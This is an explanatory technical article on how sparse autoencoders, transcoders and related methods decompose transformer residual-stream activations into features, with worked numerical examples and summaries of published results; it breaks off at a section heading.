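# Sparse Autoencoder Features and Subspaces of the Transformer Residual Stream: How They Are Found and Tested

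## What is the residual stream, and why try to take it apart?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, takes a text and computes a score for every word or piece of a word that might come next. It does this in a series of layers, which pass along their intermediate results in long lists of numbers called the residual stream. The layers have no other channel between them, so anything the model has computed about a text by the halfway point, such as what language it is in, must be somewhere in those lists. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. They therefore put much of their effort into splitting the residual stream into parts that people can name, and into testing whether those parts affect what the model does.

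### From tokens to logits

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. The model has a learned vector, called the embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and this vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. A text of ten tokens has ten residual-stream vectors. Each vector contains 2,880 numbers in two openly available models, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

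Each layer has two blocks. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. A head multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to get a shorter "value" vector. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors at the current and earlier positions, with weights that depend on how well a "query" from the current position matches a "key" from each of those positions. It multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. The gpt-oss models have 64 heads per layer, each working in only 64 dimensions. The second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons computes a weighted sum of the incoming numbers, passes it through a non-linear function, and adds a fixed output vector, scaled by the result, to the residual stream.

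Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying the stream's vector by a matrix, usually after rescaling the vector to a standard size, and "writes" to the stream by adding a vector. The added vector stays in the stream unless a later layer adds its negative.

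The unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the stream's final vector into scores called logits, one per vocabulary token. For example, suppose the stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has two tokens, "cat" and "dog", whose rows in W_U are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A final vector of (2, 1) then gives "cat" a logit of 2 and "dog" a logit of 1, which the softmax function converts into probabilities of about 73% and 27%.

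The 2,880 numbers are hard to read one by one because the residual stream has, in the words of Elhage and colleagues, no privileged basis. Nothing in the architecture makes its 17th coordinate a more natural unit than any other direction. If someone rotated the whole stream, and rotated every matrix that touches it to match, every individual number would change but the outputs would stay the same. The stream also carries the output of many more neurons than it has dimensions. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

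### Directions, projections and subspaces

The coordinates mean little by themselves, so interpretability researchers use a few ideas from linear algebra that do not depend on them. An activation is the value of an internal vector on one particular input. A direction is a vector of length 1 in the same space, such as u = (0.6, 0.8) in the plane. The component of an activation h along u measures how much of h lies in that direction. It is calculated by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, so for h = (2, 1) it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. The projection of h onto u is the component times u, which is (1.2, 1.6). The simplest form of ablation subtracts this projection from h, leaving (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to u.

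The span of several vectors is the set of all their weighted sums. In three dimensions, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) span the plane of all points (a, b, 0). Adding (3, 2, 0) to these vectors doesn't change the span, because it equals the first vector plus twice the second. This plane is a linear subspace, and its dimension is 2, the number of independent directions in it. The projection of (2, 1, 5) onto the plane is (2, 1, 0).

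Explained variance measures how much of the spread in a set of activations lies within a subspace. For example, the four points (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) have a mean of zero. Their squared distances from the mean add up to 20, of which the horizontal axis accounts for 18, or 90%, and the vertical axis for 10%. An axis with a smaller share of the variance can still matter more to the output. If the next layer uses only the vertical axis, the horizontal axis has no effect on the output despite its 90% share.

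### Concepts as directions

A natural place to look for meaning is the single neuron in an MLP block. The coordinates are special there because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which favours aligning concepts with neurons during training. Some neurons do respond to one recognisable thing. Many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. For example, a polysemantic neuron might be active on legal text, DNA sequences and Hebrew script. Researchers disagree about how common such neurons are, and some argued in 2026 that most neurons have one main role.

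The usual alternative is to treat a concept as a direction that need not line up with any neuron. Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) formalizes this by writing the activation on input x as A z(x), where the columns of the fixed matrix A are the directions and the function z assigns each input a list of non-negative strengths, nearly all of them zero. The hypothesis is appealing partly because of old results on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". It also suits the architecture, because a neuron starts by taking a weighted sum and can therefore pick out a feature that lies along a direction in a single step.

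*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Researchers have found features that violate the strong version, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, though it grants that directions approximate many features well. No counterexample can refute the weak version, so Lee and colleagues want each claim tied to one model, one place in it, one feature and one set of inputs.

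Whether a linear classifier can read information from a model's activations can depend on how researchers define the feature. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers reached only 62–75% accuracy at identifying whether a square held a black or a white piece. Accuracy rose to 99% when they instead identified whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The activations encoded the board relative to the player about to move, which the researchers had not first thought to test.

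### Three features in two dimensions

If features are directions, a space of 2,880 dimensions can hold only 2,880 of them at right angles to one another. A language model presumably needs many more. The superposition hypothesis is that the model uses more directions than it has dimensions, so some of them overlap.

The smallest interesting case has three features in a plane, with directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87), each 120 degrees from the others. The cosine of the angle between any two is −0.5, so when only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, a reading along d₂ or d₃ gives −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference. A ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, removes the error in this example.

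| True strengths | Readings along d₁, d₂, d₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly. Two equal features are each recovered at half strength, a weak feature disappears beside a strong one, and three equal features cancel out. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more occur together on only 0.7% of inputs. That rises to 50% if each is present half the time, which is too often for the scheme to be useful.

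*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which made superposition a standard idea in the field, trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover the list through a ReLU. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the result depended on sparsity, the share of the time that a feature is absent. When the features were always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

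Their analysis of the training loss explains the pattern as a tradeoff between the benefit of storing a feature and the interference it causes. For a network without a ReLU, and with equally important features, the loss behaves like the sum of (1 − length²)² for each feature and the squared dot product for each ordered pair of directions. Leaving out the third feature and keeping the other two at right angles gives a loss of 1. The triangle gives six times 0.25, or 1.5, and shortening its arrows can lower this to 1 but no further, so storing the third feature doesn't reduce the loss. With a ReLU, and one feature present at a time, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, and the triangle's loss is 0. In a transformer, the residual stream itself doesn't apply a non-linear function, but the MLP neurons that read from it do.

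The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that exponentially many features still fit when the next layer has to recover them by linear readings alone, but it leaves open how much of this capacity trained models use. Elhage and colleagues were also cautious about extending their findings from toy networks to real ones. If real models do store features in roughly this way, taking an activation apart means finding a long list of overlapping directions and working out which few of them are active.

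### Three claims about a subspace

If a researcher finds a handful of directions that seem to carry information about which language a text is in, the most modest claim is that the language can be read from them. The usual evidence is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the language from the activation. But a probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. For example, a network's output might depend only on the first of two coordinates, while the second happens to track the language. A probe could then predict the language perfectly from the second coordinate, even though changing that coordinate would not affect the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) makes this point formally with a similar simple network.

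A stronger claim is that changing the subspace changes what the model does. The evidence for this comes from interventions such as ablation and patching. Patching replaces part of an activation with its value from another input. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used both probes and patching on a 12-layer vision transformer that counts shapes in an image. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from the positions where the shapes were, yet copying one shape's activation from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from the same positions with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those positions had no effect. The mismatch held across 20 pairs of images, in one small model with an artificial task. This shows that a probe result cannot replace an intervention,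 but not how often the two disagree in a language model.

The most ambitious claim is that the subspace is a component with its own function. An intervention that changes behaviour does not settle this, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) illustrate with zebra finches in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Suddenly silencing one region of a finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover their song. The sudden silencing disrupts downstream circuits, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region does. Similarly, in transformers, later components partly compensate for an ablated attention head. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state in advance which operation a component performs, and to predict from this where an effect should appear and what should stay unchanged.

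*Representation in large language models* (2025), a philosophical account, sets a weaker standard. It holds that an internal state has a mechanistic role if it causally contributes to the mechanisms behind a behaviour, and it accepts a change in that behaviour after an intervention as evidence. This may be enough to call the state a representation, but it is not enough to call it a component with a particular job. Cutting a radio's power cable also stops the music, even though the cable doesn't select the station.

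Global workspace theory, a theory of how information becomes conscious in the human brain, describes a functional role. Bernard Baars developed it in the 1980s. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, trace the name to artificial intelligence, where it meant a short-lived memory through which many specialised programs solve a problem together. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the theory as follows. Separate processors for vision, language or movement work in parallel and without awareness, until the brain selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to all of them. The person can then report it and reason with it. The workspace holds very little at a time, and information enters it abruptly, when activity jumps to a sustained and widespread state called ignition about a quarter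 of a second after a stimulus. The theory remains contested. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, tested preregistered predictions on 256 people and confirmed some of them, but found no general ignition when a stimulus disappeared. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, claim that a set of representations they call the J-space forms a global workspace. For any such claim about a language model to hold, the store must be small, many different processes must draw on it, and routine processing must be able to go on without it.

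## How does a sparse autoencoder turn an activation into features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of an already trained language model. It learns a large dictionary of directions and tries to rebuild each activation from only a few of them. Researchers don't specify what any direction should mean, but they hope that the directions that rebuild activations in the smallest combinations are the features the model itself represents.

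### The basic algorithm

Training an SAE starts with a large collection of activations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) ran a small transformer on 40 million passages of text and recorded the activation vector inside an MLP block at 250 tokens in each. They shuffled the 10 billion vectors so that each training batch mixed vectors from many texts. Many later SAEs use activations from the residual stream at one layer instead.

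The encoder then turns an activation x, a list of n numbers, into a much longer list f:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Each entry of f belongs to one latent. To compute it, the encoder subtracts a fixed vector b_dec from x, takes the dot product of the result with the latent's row of W_enc, adds the latent's bias from b_enc, and applies the ReLU. A latent is active on x if its entry is above zero.

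The decoder rebuilds the activation from f:

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Column i of W_dec is the direction dᵢ of latent i, so x̂ is b_dec plus the sum of all the directions, each multiplied by its latent's value. Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the latents' values. Researchers would prefer to penalise the number of active latents, known as L0, but a small change to a weight usually leaves that number the same, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. They use the L1 penalty instead because it changes smoothly with the weights.

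This substitute can be made smaller without making f sparser. Halving every value in f and doubling every column of W_dec halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Bricken and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of every column at 1. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiplied each value in the penalty by the length of its column.

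A latent's encoder row can differ from its decoder direction. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) forced the two to be equal in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, but Bricken and colleagues found a benefit in letting them differ. Three of their latents responded to different sorts of base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. Their decoder directions were similar, but their encoder rows pointed further apart, which made each latent less likely to respond to the others' inputs. In a replication on another small model, Neel Nanda found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder row and its decoder direction.

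### One activation by hand

In a two-dimensional example, the dictionary has four directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), d₃ = (−0.6, 0.8) and d₄ = (0, −1). The encoder's rows equal these directions, and b_dec is (1, 0). Subtracting b_dec from the activation x = (2.2, 1.6) leaves (1.2, 1.6), which is 2 × d₂, so the ideal code is (0, 2, 0, 0).

The components of (1.2, 1.6) along the four directions are 1.2, 2, 0.56 and −1.6. The code depends on how the encoder processes these numbers.

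| Encoder rule | Code f | Reconstruction x̂ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no encoder bias | 1.2, 2, 0.56, 0 | (3.06, 2.05) | 0.95 |
| ReLU, bias of −1.2 on every latent | 0, 0.8, 0, 0 | (1.48, 0.64) | 1.44 |
| Keep only the largest value | 0, 2, 0, 0 | (2.2, 1.6) | 0 |
| Keep values above 1.5 | 0, 2, 0, 0 | (2.2, 1.6) | 0 |

Without a bias, latents 1 and 3 are active only because their directions overlap with d₂, which is the interference that superposition causes. A negative bias sets both to zero, but it also lowers the correct latent from 2 to 0.8. A trained encoder can reduce the problem by tilting its rows, as with the base64 latents. But a ReLU encoder uses one operation both to select latents and to measure their strength, so a bias negative enough to remove false activations also lowers the correct ones. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024)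 uses a similar toy example to argue for separating selection from measurement.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty lowers the values further, even if the encoder selects the right latents. Researchers call this effect shrinkage. Suppose that latent 2 is the only active one and its true strength is 2. Training pushes its value f towards the minimum of (2 − f)² + λf, which is at f = 2 − λ/2, or 1.75 when λ = 0.5. The penalty subtracts the same amount, λ/2, from a strength of 20, and it sets a latent to zero if its true strength is below λ/2.

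In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) measured the shrinkage of latent values in trained SAEs. For each activation, they kept the decoder and the set of active latents fixed and solved for the latent values that gave the best reconstruction. In SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the values rose on average, as one would expect if training had shrunk them. SAEs trained without the penalty showed no such bias.

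### Choosing the active latents

Gao and colleagues removed the penalty by adopting the TopK rule, which Makhzani and Frey had introduced for autoencoders in 2013. The encoder becomes

f = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then the squared error alone, and the researcher chooses the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it. Correcting the values of the L1-trained SAEs closed only part of their gap to the TopK SAEs, so shrinkage doesn't account for the whole difference.

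TopK has the drawback of using exactly k latents on every token, regardless of how much there is to represent. The SAE also becomes tuned to its k. When Gao and colleagues let a trained SAE use slightly more latents, its reconstructions improved, but with many more they became much worse. Adding a second loss, computed with 4k latents and given one-eighth of the weight, fixed this but made reconstructions with k latents slightly less accurate.

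Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of B activations, the rule keeps the B × k largest values across the batch, so k is only the average number of latents per activation. One of their SAEs used a single latent on some activations and more than 80 on others. The marker that opens every text, which carries little information, was among those that used the fewest. *Priors in Time* (2025) explains that TopK has a separate Lagrange multiplier for each input, while BatchTopK has one for the whole batch. The multiplier acts as a penalty for using another latent, so BatchTopK applies the same penalty to every activation in the batch.

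After training, the SAE instead keeps every value above a fixed threshold, so that a latent's value doesn't depend on which other texts are in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues estimate this threshold by averaging the smallest value that the training rule keeps in each of several batches.

JumpReLU SAEs, the design of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, have a threshold from the start, and each latent learns its own. If zᵢ is the latent's value before the non-linear step and θᵢ is its threshold, then

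fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

The loss is ‖x − x̂‖² plus λ times the number of active latents, so it penalises L0 directly. Moving a threshold slightly changes nothing on most inputs, so gradient descent gets a gradient of zero. But the average loss over many inputs does change smoothly. Raising θᵢ switches off the activations just above it, which adds reconstruction error but lowers the penalty by λ for each one. Training estimates both effects from activations in a narrow window around the threshold, and raises the threshold when the penalty falls by more than the error grows. Gated SAEs, an earlier design, also separate selecting latents from measuring their strength. If both steps share encoder weights, Gated SAEs are equivalent to JumpReLU SAEs.

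JumpReLU's practical drawback is that researchers must find the right λ by trial and error. Whether it is more accurate than BatchTopK depends on the model and the measure. On GPT-2 Small, Bussmann and colleagues got better results with BatchTopK at every sparsity level. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK rebuilt the activations more accurately, but with 32 or 64 active latents, the JumpReLU reconstructions did less damage to the model's predictions.

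### Dead latents

A latent that is never active contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it ordinarily receives no gradient and cannot recover. Researchers call a latent dead if it stays inactive over a large sample, often 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and roughly 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead, respectively.

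Bricken and colleagues resampled dead latents at four points during training. They gave each dead latent a new direction, copied from an activation that the SAE was reconstructing badly. They made its encoder row short so the latent would respond only weakly at first and not disrupt the others. The loss still jumped after each resampling.

Gao and colleagues used a smoother remedy. They initialized each encoder row to equal its decoder direction, and added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the active ones, e = x − x̂. The dead latents with the largest values, usually 512 of them, produce a reconstruction ê of that error. The auxiliary loss is ‖e − ê‖², with a small weight such as 1/32. With these changes, 7% of latents were dead in their largest SAE, which had 16 million, compared with up to 90% without any remedy. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark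 built on artificial data, still uses this loss and reduces its weight when few latents are dead.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Even an SAE with accurate values and no dead latents can learn an unhelpful dictionary, because the sparsest description of an activation isn't always the most natural one. Every comma is a punctuation mark, so an SAE with one latent for punctuation and another for commas must activate both on a comma. If the comma latent's direction also includes the punctuation direction, one latent is enough. The general latent may then stop responding to commas, which researchers call feature absorption, or break up entirely into specific latents, which they call feature splitting. Larger dictionaries have more room for both.

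Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, respond by changing the reconstruction term. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose several dictionary sizes m₁ < m₂ < …, the last of which is the full dictionary. The loss becomes

Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖², summed over the sizes m, plus the auxiliary loss

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone. With sizes of 1,000 and 16,000, for example, the first 1,000 latents must rebuild every activation as well as they can without help. A latent for punctuation is worth more to them than one for commas, and the comma latent can come later in the order without replacing it.

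In a test on artificial data in 20 dimensions, some features occurred only together with a more general "parent" feature. In a standard SAE, the parent's latent stopped activating whenever one of the child features was present, while in the Matryoshka SAE it stayed active. The Matryoshka SAE reconstructs activations slightly less accurately and takes modestly longer to train. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nothing in the design ensures that two training runs find the same latents.

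### Solving for the code afresh

SAEs are a form of sparse dictionary learning. Given data vectors xᵢ, sparse dictionary learning finds a dictionary D, and a code zᵢ with few non-zero entries for each vector, that minimize the sum of ‖xᵢ − D zᵢ‖². Olshausen and Field showed in 1996 how to learn such a dictionary from unlabeled data, and the approach became influential in image processing.

Even when the dictionary is known, finding the best sparse code for a vector is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case. Pursuit algorithms approximate the best code by running a new search for each input. Matching pursuit, which Mallat and Zhang published in 1993, repeatedly picks the dictionary direction that best matches what remains of the vector and subtracts that direction's contribution.

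In terms of the four directions from before, the vector (1.2, 3.2) equals 3 × d₂ + 1 × d₃. Its components along the four directions are 1.2, 3.28, 1.84 and −3.2. If the code must be non-negative, the best match is d₂. Subtracting 3.28 × d₂ leaves (−0.77, 0.58), whose only positive component is 0.92, along d₃. After two steps the code is (0, 3.28, 0.92, 0). The directions are right, but the strengths are slightly off because d₂ and d₃ overlap, so the component along d₂ includes part of the d₃ term.

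Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects this by solving for all the chosen strengths together after each new choice. In this example, it gives strengths of exactly 3 and 1. Solving for them all takes a lot of computation when there are many directions, so after adding a direction, gradient pursuit instead adjusts all the chosen strengths together by one step along the gradient of the squared error. It uses the step length that reduces the error most. A non-negative version considers only directions with positive components and sets any negative strength to zero.

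An SAE's encoder calculates every latent's value in one pass, so if its rows equalled the four directions, it would also give d₁ a value of 1.2. Pursuit avoids this false positive because the component along d₁ becomes negative once d₂ has been subtracted. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic methods but preferred a trained encoder, partly because using one pass per activation made it practical to train on 8 billion activations. They also worried that iterative methods are "too strong" and might recover information that the model itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder works much like an MLP block, so they expected it to have similar limits. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because an SAE with millions of latents is far wider than the MLP blocks that read from the same stream.

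*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents MP-SAE, an SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder. Matching pursuit also suits a dictionary from another source, such as one vector for each token in the vocabulary, because it needs no trained encoder.

### Transcoders

An SAE describes an activation at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it. Suppose an MLP block reads a direction for "Paris" from the residual stream and writes a direction for "France". An SAE trained on the block's output might find the "France" direction, but not its link to "Paris".

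A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it takes the vector x that enters an MLP block and is trained to predict the block's output, MLP(x). Training minimises the squared error of this prediction, while a sparsity penalty or a rule such as TopK limits how many latents are active. Each latent then describes one step of computation, in which its encoder row picks out a direction in the input and its decoder column gives the direction it adds to the output. In the example, a single latent could detect "Paris" in the input and add "France" to the output. Researchers can replace the dense MLP block with the transcoder and trace which latents affect which others. However, a close match between the outputs doesn't prove that the block performs the same steps as the transcoder, because different computations can give the same result.

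In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and the later ones, so a feature that persists through ten layers doesn't need a separate latent for each. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) enforces sparsity by ranking the latents of all layers together and keeping only the K with the highest scores, so layers with more to represent can have more active latents. Its auxiliary loss, which revives dead latents, also ranks them across all layers.

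### How latents get names

Training gives each latent a number and a direction, but no meaning. To name a latent, researchers usually start by collecting the texts on which it is most active. If these all mention the Golden Gate Bridge, as they did for one latent that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet, the latent is easy to name.

The tokens a latent promotes also help show what it represents. Multiplying its decoder direction by the unembedding matrix W_U shows how the direction would change each token's logit if it passed straight to the output. This gives only the direct effect, but later layers may also use the direction in ways that change the logits. Ablating the latent measures both effects together. When Cunningham and colleagues removed a latent that responds to apostrophes, the logit that fell most was the one for "s", which often follows an apostrophe in English.

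Nobody can read the texts for millions of latents, so researchers have language models write the descriptions, then score each description by how well a model can use it to predict the latent's behaviour on new text. Bricken and colleagues showed Claude 49 examples of text for each latent, with activations rounded to a scale from 0 to 9, and asked for a short description. In a new conversation, Claude saw only the description and 60 new excerpts of nine tokens each, and predicted the activation on every token. The score was the rank correlation between the 540 predictions and the true values.

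Scores vary a great deal. Cunningham and colleagues, who used GPT-4 for the descriptions, listed the results for the first five latents in one of their dictionaries:

| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number "5", and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
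| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

A description can also score well because the test is too easy. Gao and colleagues describe a case where something inside a model responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a description that covered every use of "stop" scored highly because it caught all the true cases and the test did little to penalise the false ones. Bricken and colleagues guarded against this by including excerpts in which the tokens that most strongly activate a latent appear in other contexts. They also sampled weak activations as well as strong ones, because many neurons seem to have a single meaning when one reads only the texts that activate them most.

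Claude also guessed, from a latent's description alone, whether the latent promotes a given token. It was right 74% of the time on average for latents and 58% for neurons, where chance would be 50%. This test adds independent evidence, because SAE training doesn't use what the later parts of the model do with a direction. The activation scores are weaker evidence about the model, because latents from a transformer with shuffled weights had a higher median score than latents from the trained one. This was largely because many of the shuffled model's latents responded to a single token and were easy to describe.

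Templeton and colleagues tested a narrower claim, that the described concept is present when a latent is active. Claude 3 Opus rated how well about 1,000 activations of each of several selected latents matched the latent's description. Strong activations almost always matched, while weaker ones included related things. For the Golden Gate Bridge latent, these included other bridges and tourist attractions.

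### From small models to GPT-4

Early SAEs were trained on images. Those trained on handwritten digits, for example, learned latents for edges, according to *Position* (2025). Researchers first applied sparse dictionaries to language models around 2021, and two papers in autumn 2023 made SAEs a standard tool. Within nine months, dictionaries had grown from thousands of latents to millions.

| Work | Model | Latents | Result |
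|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues, 2023 | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Twice the width of the residual stream in the main comparison | Descriptions scored well above those for other decompositions in early layers, but hardly better in the last |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | One-layer transformer with 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the MLP block's contribution to prediction |
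| Templeton and colleagues, 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Fewer than 300 active latents per token explained at least 65% of the variance |
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through | 16 million | With the reconstruction in place of the activation, GPT-4 predicted text as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute |

The larger SAEs also had more abstract latents. Some latents in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAE responded to the same concept in several languages and in images, although the SAE was trained only on text. The GPT-4 result was less encouraging, even though the same SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance by the older measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting the activation to zero. Setting a residual stream to zero does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction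 scores well by comparison.

Training at this scale is expensive, so much research uses SAEs that others have released. For GPT-2 Small, the usual choice is a set by Joseph Bloom with 24,576 latents at each of 12 points in the residual stream, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). The website Neuronpedia displays an automated label for each latent. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope (2024) covers all layers of the Gemma 2 models at several dictionary sizes. Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope are similar releases for the Llama and Qwen models.

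The core of the method has changed little. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still trains an encoder and a decoder with a loss that combines reconstruction and sparsity. Several recent designs start from BatchTopK and change what the SAE has to represent. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds a learned timescale to each latent because some properties of a text, such as its topic, last much longer than others.

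The residual stream carries information forward, so SAEs trained separately at different layers learn much of the same information. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) addresses this repetition by predicting a later layer's activation from an earlier one with a linear map plus a constant, then training the later SAE only on what the prediction misses. On Pythia-1.4B, with SAEs of 65,536 latents at four layers, this method explained 78–86% of the activations' variance, compared with 82–90% for ordinary SAEs. But it harmed the model's predictions less when the activations at all four layers were replaced with reconstructions computed from the unmodified model's activations. When the replacements were made one after another in a single run, so that errors could build up, the new method did better than ordinary SAEs with 160 or 320 active latents and worse at the lowest sparsity settings.

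## Are the features an SAE finds really the model's own?

An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately from latents with sensible names without having found the features the model itself uses. For example, the vector (1, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it is also a single step along the diagonal, and it is impossible to tell from the vector alone which description matches the model's computation. Researchers therefore run other tests, such as checking whether two SAEs trained on the same activations find the same latents, and whether the latents are more useful than random directions.

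### Two measures of fidelity

The usual measure of accuracy is explained variance:

1 − (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect SAE scores 1, and an SAE that always outputs the average scores 0. Large distances dominate the formula, so an SAE can score well while missing a direction that has little of the variance but matters to the next layer.

To catch such cases, researchers also run the model with x̂ in place of x and record how much its loss rises. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If p falls from 50% to 45%, the loss on that token rises by about 0.11.

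It is hard to say how large a rise in loss is acceptable. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that SAE reconstructions raise the loss more than random errors of the same size, which suggested that SAEs lose information especially important to the model's predictions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes later work by other researchers in which the gap disappeared when the random errors pointed along the difference between two real activations. Errors in arbitrary directions seem to raise the loss less than errors in directions along which the model's activations vary.

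### Dark matter

Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error, e = x − x̂, shrinks towards a limit above zero as dictionaries grow. Engels and colleagues studied this error, which they call dark matter, using released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted linear maps from the activation to the error on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

Outside the first and last few layers, a linear function of the activation predicted roughly 70–95% of the variance in the SAE error's squared length. Linear maps explained only 15–72% of the variance in the error vector itself, with lower figures for wider SAEs and for those with more active latents.

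If an SAE has no latent for a direction u, its error always contains the activation's projection onto u, which is a linear function of the activation. We would therefore expect linearly predictable error if SAEs mostly failed to learn some large subspaces. Shrinkage could also make the error linearly predictable, but Engels and colleagues found that it wasn't the main cause.

In the middle layers, the remaining, non-linear part of the error made up about the same share of the activation's variance as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active latents stayed the same. New SAEs trained on this part reconstructed it poorly, and their latents were less interpretable. It still damaged the model's predictions in proportion to its size. Computing the latent activations with gradient pursuit reduced it only slightly, while using the outputs of SAEs from earlier in the model reduced it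 more.

A subspace spanned by decoder directions can miss part of a concept. If a behaviour survives the removal of such a subspace, the model may still be getting the information from the SAE's reconstruction error, e. The method used to ablate a latent also matters. Subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the original activation leaves e in place, so any change in behaviour comes from the latent. Running the model on x̂ − fᵢdᵢ also removes e, so the change in behaviour combines the latent's effect with the damage from an imperfect reconstruction.

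### Good reconstructions from the wrong directions

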